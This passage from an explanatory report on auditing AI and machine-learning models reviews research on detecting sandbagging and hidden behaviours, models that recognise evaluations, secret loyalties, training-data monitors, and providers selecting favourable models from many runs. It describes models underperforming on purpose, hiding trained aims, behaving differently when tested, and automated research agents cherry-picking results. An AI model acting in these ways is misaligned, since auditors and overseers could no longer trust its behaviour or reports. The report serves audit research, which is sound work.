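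The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. As with some backdoors, removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Removal may be enough for an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do.

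The game involved only one team and a few models, so it can't give reliable error rates. It also didn't include a proof of training. Such a proof would not have identified the sandbaggers by itself, but auditors who could read the complete training data might have noticed the weaker model's wrong answers in it.

### Which tools help an automated auditor

Games with human teams are slow, and a team that has learned the secret can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which questions a model and then makes ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. They tested 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. All 56 were also trained not to admit to their hidden behaviour.

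The automated auditor could always chat with the suspect model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. The table gives the success rate for each set-up where Sheshadri and colleagues report an overall figure.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another automated auditor | Queries | 30.9% |
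| A helper model writes openings that the suspect must continue as its own reply | Queries | 51.6% |
| A helper model gets the suspect to write the user's next message | Queries | 53.2% |
| A helper model gets the suspect to continue plain text | Queries | 58.0% |
| Shifting the suspect's internal activity towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only query the model. For example, one audited model secretly gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. But when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

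These techniques depended on the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and collected the results. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. The auditor never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that examine a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with stronger training against confession. Extra information can hurt by creating false leads. For example, models that the auditor had steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

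How a model acquired its hidden aim affected the success rate nearly as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Szablewski and colleagues studied this dependence more closely by training 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still gave very different results depending on the training method. The tools often did worst when the quirk came from examples mixed into the model's normal training instead of a separate stage at the end, and a provider with something to hide could choose either method.

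Queries also work less well on models that rarely voice their hidden aims, and these models are probably the more worrying ones. In a 2026 experiment with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* found that query-based audits succeeded more often on models that voiced their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours would also help find ones that arise naturally.

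The auditor's set-up can change the result too. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating on coding tasks that have no honest solution. They used Petri, a program in which an auditor model invents a scenario, the suspect model acts in it, and judge models score the suspect's behaviour from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor model a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score for one pair of auditor and suspect from 4.8 to 1.3. With another pair, giving the auditor model records of the suspect's behaviour in a related test raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. A provider with a say in the set-up could therefore make its model look good without changing the model, so the auditor should settle the set-up before seeing any scores.

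### When a model secretly favours someone

A secret loyalty to one person is especially hard to find because most conversations have nothing to do with that person. Lamerton and Roger tested models that secretly favoured a particular politician. They used five query techniques with fixed prompts, including direct questions, and collected 30 answers per technique from each model.

No answer revealed the model's loyalty until the auditors knew which politician it favoured, even when they knew the circumstances that brought the loyalty out. Once they knew the name, the most successful technique revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers (17%).

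The 17% is a rate per answer, so an auditor who keeps asking could have a higher chance of detecting the loyalty. If each answer has a 10% chance of revealing it, the chance that none of 30 independent answers does is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Comparison models without the loyalty produced no confirmed cases under these techniques, so even one would have been significant. But when harmful examples made up a smaller share of the training data, no technique produced more than one revealing answer in 30, and at the lowest share none produced any.

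The harder problem is knowing whom to ask about. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every plausible combination of person and circumstance, but they consider this too expensive for even a moderately broad search. Testing 200 politicians in 50 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations and would still miss a loyalty to someone who wasn't on the list. The insurer's auditor would face the same problem if the chatbot quietly steered customers towards one repair company.

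### Reading the training data

The auditor might do better by examining the model's training data. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 random examples from each of three training datasets and rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the examples with the top rating were actually harmful.

| Harmful share of the dataset | Examples rated 5 | Of those, actually harmful |
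|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Querying the models trained on these same datasets revealed almost nothing, even with the politician's name, which the monitor did not need.

The counts are too small to establish that the monitor's flags became less reliable as the harmful share fell. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92% for the first row and from 6% to 79% for the last. In the first sample, the monitor also gave its top rating to fewer than half of the expected number of harmful examples.

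Lamerton and Roger argue that even one correct flag is enough to start an investigation, which works if someone can check the flags. The monitor wrongly gave its top rating to two examples in each sample of 100. At that rate, a dataset of a million examples would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Lamerton and Roger cite an experiment in which around 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. If the dataset contained 250 such documents and the monitor caught every one, only about one flag in 80 would be correct. An auditor would need to reread the flagged examples more carefully to find the harmful ones.

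A proof of training shows which data the provider used, but an auditor still has to read them. Without the proof, the provider could give the auditor a clean dataset and train on a different one.

The auditor therefore needs both the proof and access to the data. If the data must stay secret, the provider could run an agreed monitor on every example and prove the results in zero knowledge, but proving the training already takes a lot of computation, and this would add more.

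Access alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will look closely enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites researchers who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets.

Careful reading of the training data can also fail, because harmful traits can pass into a model through data that look harmless (Cloud and colleagues, 2025; Draganov, Dur and colleagues, *Phantom Transfer*, 2026). Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend checking where the data came from and auditing the finished model as well. In their audits, direct questioning raised suspicion about the simpler manipulated models every time, but also in 30% of the checks on a clean model. It worked much less well on models whose behaviour depended on a trigger.

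### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A finite set of queries can show that a model has a fault, but can't show that it has none without further assumptions. The result also depends on which questions the auditor thinks to ask.

An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, instead of finding harmful inputs by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, as Taylor and colleagues' auditors did.

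Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it doesn't do this, but it might in the next one. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers. This is hard to show for a large model, and some cryptographic backdoors stay hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights.

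*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues on practical grounds that every audit needs at least query access. Queries test the specific system under audit, work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. They also carry less risk for the provider than deeper access. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because a provider that doesn't have to supply proofs of inference can change the answers it gives the auditor.

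An auditor with the weights can also send queries, so the success rates in *AuditBench* give little reason to rely on queries alone. The experiment also tested only a few tools, all used by the same automated auditor. Its best query techniques require more control than a public chat window normally gives. Draganov and colleagues, for example, could write the opening of a model's reply only when the model's weights were public. An auditor limited to the insurer's chatbot would be closer to the 35.5% success rate that *AuditBench* measured for chat alone.

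Providers could grant deeper access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's tools on the provider's servers, or a secure room at the provider's offices. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality rules that could serve as a model. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, because passing an audit means little without that information.

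### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Committing to the weights does not solve this problem, because the same weights can produce different behaviour in a test and in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models picked out the test about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

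A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real coding work. Their reasoning referred to being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones. They did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. Their success rate was 61% when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but 23% when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, which made ignoring the warnings seem right.

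Auditors can't count on a model to disclose that it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

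An auditor could examine real conversations instead of running artificial tests, much as OATH measures fairness on customers' own queries. With the insurer's chatbot, the auditor would have to read what customers wrote about their illnesses and accidents, and would still have to recognise a hidden aim when it appeared.

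## Picking one model from many honest runs

A provider can get the model it wants without tampering with any training run. The insurer can train 300 models on genuine claims, each exactly as declared, and submit the one that suits it. The proof of training for that model is valid because it covers only a single run, so it can't reveal manipulation through the choice of run.

This works because equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, distinguish two ways to exploit it. In *hard manipulation*, the provider trains a model and then edits its parameters to get the output it wants. In *soft manipulation*, it trains many models by plausible procedures and picks one that gives that output. Either way, the final model has to predict almost as well as an honest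 one. If L is a model's error on held-out data and L* is the error of an honestly chosen reference model, the provider can use any model in

R = { f : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) L* }.

With ε = 1% and a reference error of 0.180, any model with an error up to 0.1818 qualifies.

### Passing a known audit set by luck

Suppose the insurer's models are slightly too inaccurate, but one honest run in 100 happens to pass on an audit set that the insurer already has. The insurer never trains on that set and only uses it to score finished models. The probability that at least one of N runs passes is

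1 − (1 − 0.01)^N.

For 300 runs, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

A fresh audit set exposes such luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the test images was 94.42%, but some runs exceeded 95%. When Jordan split the test images in half, the run that scored best on the first half did no better than average on the second. Similarly, if all 300 of the insurer's models are equally good, the one that passed is no more likely than the others to pass on new claims.

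In some of Jordan's other experiments, such as those with very short training, lucky runs did better on new data too. In such a case, the insurer would have found a better model, and the auditor would have no reason to object. Luck also has a limited effect. Accuracy in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, so a run had to beat the average by only about 0.35 points to be in the top 1%. A gain of that size cannot fix a model that gets half of all claims wrong.

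New data don't help if the provider can take the test repeatedly and report only its best result. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, users ask their own questions and vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. An unstated policy let a few companies do this and publish only the version they preferred. To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The paper recommends that the site publish every score and limit the number of private variants.

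### Selecting on a property nobody measures

A fresh audit set does not reveal that the insurer selected a model for something the auditor doesn't measure. Suppose two of the insurer's models are each wrong on 40 of every 1,000 claims. The first wrongly denies 20 and wrongly approves 20, while the second wrongly denies 35 and wrongly approves 5. Both are 96% accurate, and a larger sample would only confirm this. If the insurer picks the second, an auditor will notice only by counting wrongful denials separately. The insurer could then select on something else, such as whose claims the model denies.

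Chou and colleagues measured how much freedom this gives a provider on four datasets: HELOC (applications for home-equity credit), COMPAS, Adult (incomes from census records) and German Credit. They trained 2,398 to 2,782 models per dataset, varying the data preparation, model type, settings and random seed. They also adjusted most models' probabilities in several ways. Their reference model was the best from a smaller, ordinary search. They measured error with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

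The table shows the share of people for whom at least one model within 1% of the reference reversed the decision. In the last column, the models also had to pass checks on how well they ranked people, how realistic their probabilities were and, where the data allowed, how fair they were between groups.

| Dataset | People tested | Models within 1% | Reversible decisions | With extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
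| HELOC | 1,899 | 56 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 563 | 275 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 9,761 | 90 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German Credit | 200 | 26 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

At a tolerance of 5% and without the extra checks, the shares rose to between 18.3% and 75.8%. However, reversing different people's decisions may take different models, and an insurer that commits to one model for all its customers can't use all of those models. Soft manipulation is most useful in a dispute over a single case, where one side can choose a model with that case in mind.

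Hard manipulation was more powerful. Using the validation data, Chou and colleagues could reverse any person's decision and stay within 1% of the reference, with one exception in Adult. A large enough model has so many adjustable numbers that edits can cancel out for everyone except the target. But the COMPAS model needed 24,000 trees to separate 2,164 groups of people, and an auditor might find such an implausibly large file suspicious.

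A provider can also select a model for a statistic that combines many predictions. Chou and colleagues used data on 17,910 fire days in California to estimate the share of the risk of extreme wildfire growth that was due to climate change. The reference model's estimate was 0.32. Among 3,200 candidates, those within 1% of the reference gave estimates from −0.11 to 0.48. A negative share would mean that climate change had reduced the risk. The extra checks narrowed the range to between 0.01 and 0.32, so a company sued over its emissions could still have presented a model with an estimate near zero.

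A developer can also choose a model for the explanations that accompany its decisions. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for an accurate model whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. For features open to this manipulation, the method was on average three times as fast as random search.

When two models disagree, an algorithm called Reconcile can correct them against known outcomes until they mostly agree. Chou and colleagues paired the reference model with one chosen to reverse a particular person's decision. On HELOC, both corrected models gave the reversed decision in 6.5% of cases, compared with 1.07% when the partner was chosen at random. On German Credit, the figures were 41.85% and 19.88%. The difference is partly because a random partner often agrees with the reference model from the start.

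### What each level of disclosure reveals

Chou and colleagues compare four levels of access, each of which adds to the one before:

- **Documentation and outputs.** Both manipulations pass. The provider can describe its edits or its search in broad terms that sound routine.
- **Queries.** Both still pass, because the answers don't show that someone edited the parameters, and a selected model answers consistently.
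- **Training data and code.** The auditor can identify hard manipulation, because the code leads to the unedited model. Soft manipulation passes, because the code and data reproduce the selected model exactly.
- **A search plan registered before training.** The auditor can identify soft manipulation as well, by checking whether the model came from the plan.

This ranking assumes that providers avoid outright lies because they fear penalties. A proof of training can replace the third level when the data must stay secret, since an edited model fails it and a model picked from many honest runs passes.

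Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields from insurance to bail decisions. Every field requires some documentation, and in most, regulators or courts can ask for more. None requires a registered search plan, although some researchers register one voluntarily.

### Fixing seeds and data order in advance

The easiest way to get a different model is to run the same program with another random seed. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks on census data 50 times in each of several set-ups. Fairness between groups varied about as much when only the order of the training examples changed as when the starting weights changed too. Changing only the starting weights had little effect. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021),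 in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that whoever controls the order of genuine training examples can steer what a model learns.

The remedy is the same as for tampered randomness in backdoors. A public source supplies the seed for the starting weights and the data order only after the provider has committed to its data and training program, so the insurer can no longer try 300 seeds and keep one.

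In Luck and colleagues' general scheme, the committed training data can include the randomness used for training, but that alone does not show how many seeds the provider tried beforehand. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset, which leaves a similar gap. Even if their scheme removed the number that the provider chooses, the insurer could get a new seed by changing one character in one record.

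A provider could also make 300 commitments, receive 300 public seeds and abandon all but one run. The auditor therefore needs a public log of commitments. Because honest runs sometimes fail, the auditor also needs a rule for when a provider may restart.

If the provider has already chosen its own seed, an auditor with the data and code can repeat the training with 19 new seeds. If the submitted model wrongly denies more claims than any of the 19 others, the auditor has some evidence of selection, because a model trained from an honestly drawn seed would rank worst only about one time in 20. The test works only for properties that the auditor thinks to compare.

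### Why an auditor should not forbid selection

Developers usually train several candidate models, choose one on a validation set, and use a separate test set once at the end. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classifies trying several seeds and keeping the best as a safe practice when developers choose the model this way.

Selection can also make a model fairer. US discrimination law can make a firm liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory policy that would serve its business equally well (*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*). *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that a firm defending a model with discriminatory effects should have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives. The insurer would be making such a search if it trained 300 models and chose the fairest of the accurate ones.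 It should then test that model on new data, because improvements in fairness may not carry over (*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, 2024).

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar case for AI systems that might have harmful aims. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one without such aims, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a developer who discards failures and tries new ideas until a model passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one, up from 10%. Training a model to pass the test could leave the chance at 10%, because the model might only learn to hide its aims. But if only 1% of models were aligned and they passed just twice as often as the rest, discarding failures would raise the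 chance only from 1% to about 2%.

In the first example, 18% of attempts pass, so a developer should need five or six on average. If the developer needed 300, the assumptions were almost certainly wrong. An auditor can notice this only if they know the number of attempts.

### Registering the search plan

A registered plan lets the provider train many models but limits its freedom to choose among them afterwards. The plan would list the candidates, the data, the source of the seeds and the rule for picking a winner. If the insurer registers "lowest error on the validation data", it can't later choose a less accurate model because that model denies more claims. The auditor can also object to a bad rule before training starts.

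Knowing the number of candidates helps the auditor allow for luck. For one model, the guarantee needs 9,502 claims at δ = 0.02. If the provider may pick any of 300 candidates after seeing their scores, the same guarantee needs about 16,600. Both figures assume that the audit set is a random sample that played no part in training.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues designed a two-part form in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023). Before training, researchers state what they want to predict, which data they will use and how they will measure success. Before testing, they record the final method, its settings and seeds, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already used the test data.

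Six doctoral students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Five saw clear value in it, but several had to be reminded to commit to their choices. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept the original because of the plan. Three said they would respond to a disappointing test result by going back to the test data, which could make the final score misleading. A form alone is therefore weak protection, even when nobody intends to cheat.

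Checking a registered search also costs more than checking one model. At the lowest estimate for ZkAudit of $282 per training run, proving 300 runs would cost $84,600. The auditor could instead ask for proofs of the selected model and a random sample of the others. But if the insurer misreports a single run to hide a better model, checking 30 of the other 299 has only about a 10% chance of catching the misreported run.

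Chou and colleagues consider registration cheap and simple for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, and cite drug trials as a precedent. It suits deployed models less well, because companies keep updating them and may change what the models are meant to predict. For deployed models, Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions, so that if a customer disputes a decision, the review covers the version that made it.

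Registration could also help when AI agents select the model. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that automated research systems tended to report the candidate with the best test score, even when training and validation results favoured another. A provider using such a system could end up with a cherry-picked model without asking for one.

### Noticing undeclared runs

The insurer could search in secret first and then register the winning recipe as its plan. A public seed would remove any advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from the settings. If a certain way of preparing the data reliably leads to more wrongful denials, it will probably do so again with a new seed.

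An auditor might notice the secret search from the computing power it used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes *compute accounting*, in which a verifier estimates the total computing done and checks how much of it the declared work explains. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If declared work accounts for 98% of them, the remaining 14,400 are too few for a very large secret run but enough for many small ones.

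Electricity use can also help reveal hidden training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre that hid training behind a declared workload of answering queries. Their method detected at least 96% of runs that made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight evasion strategies hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, evasion required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) adds that a verifier who can re-run the declared work can put a much tighter limit on hidden computing.

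These methods mostly target large training runs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a monitoring system that tracks specialised chips and deliberately excludes consumer devices. An insurer can train decision trees on an ordinary office computer, where nobody would notice 300 extra runs.

The cost of training a large model discourages repeated runs. Ganesh and colleagues cite a cost of about $450,000 to train a model of GPT-3's quality, so 300 full runs would cost about $135 million. But a developer can train the main model once and vary only the cheaper final stages. Singh and colleagues describe choosing among several of the resulting models as very common.
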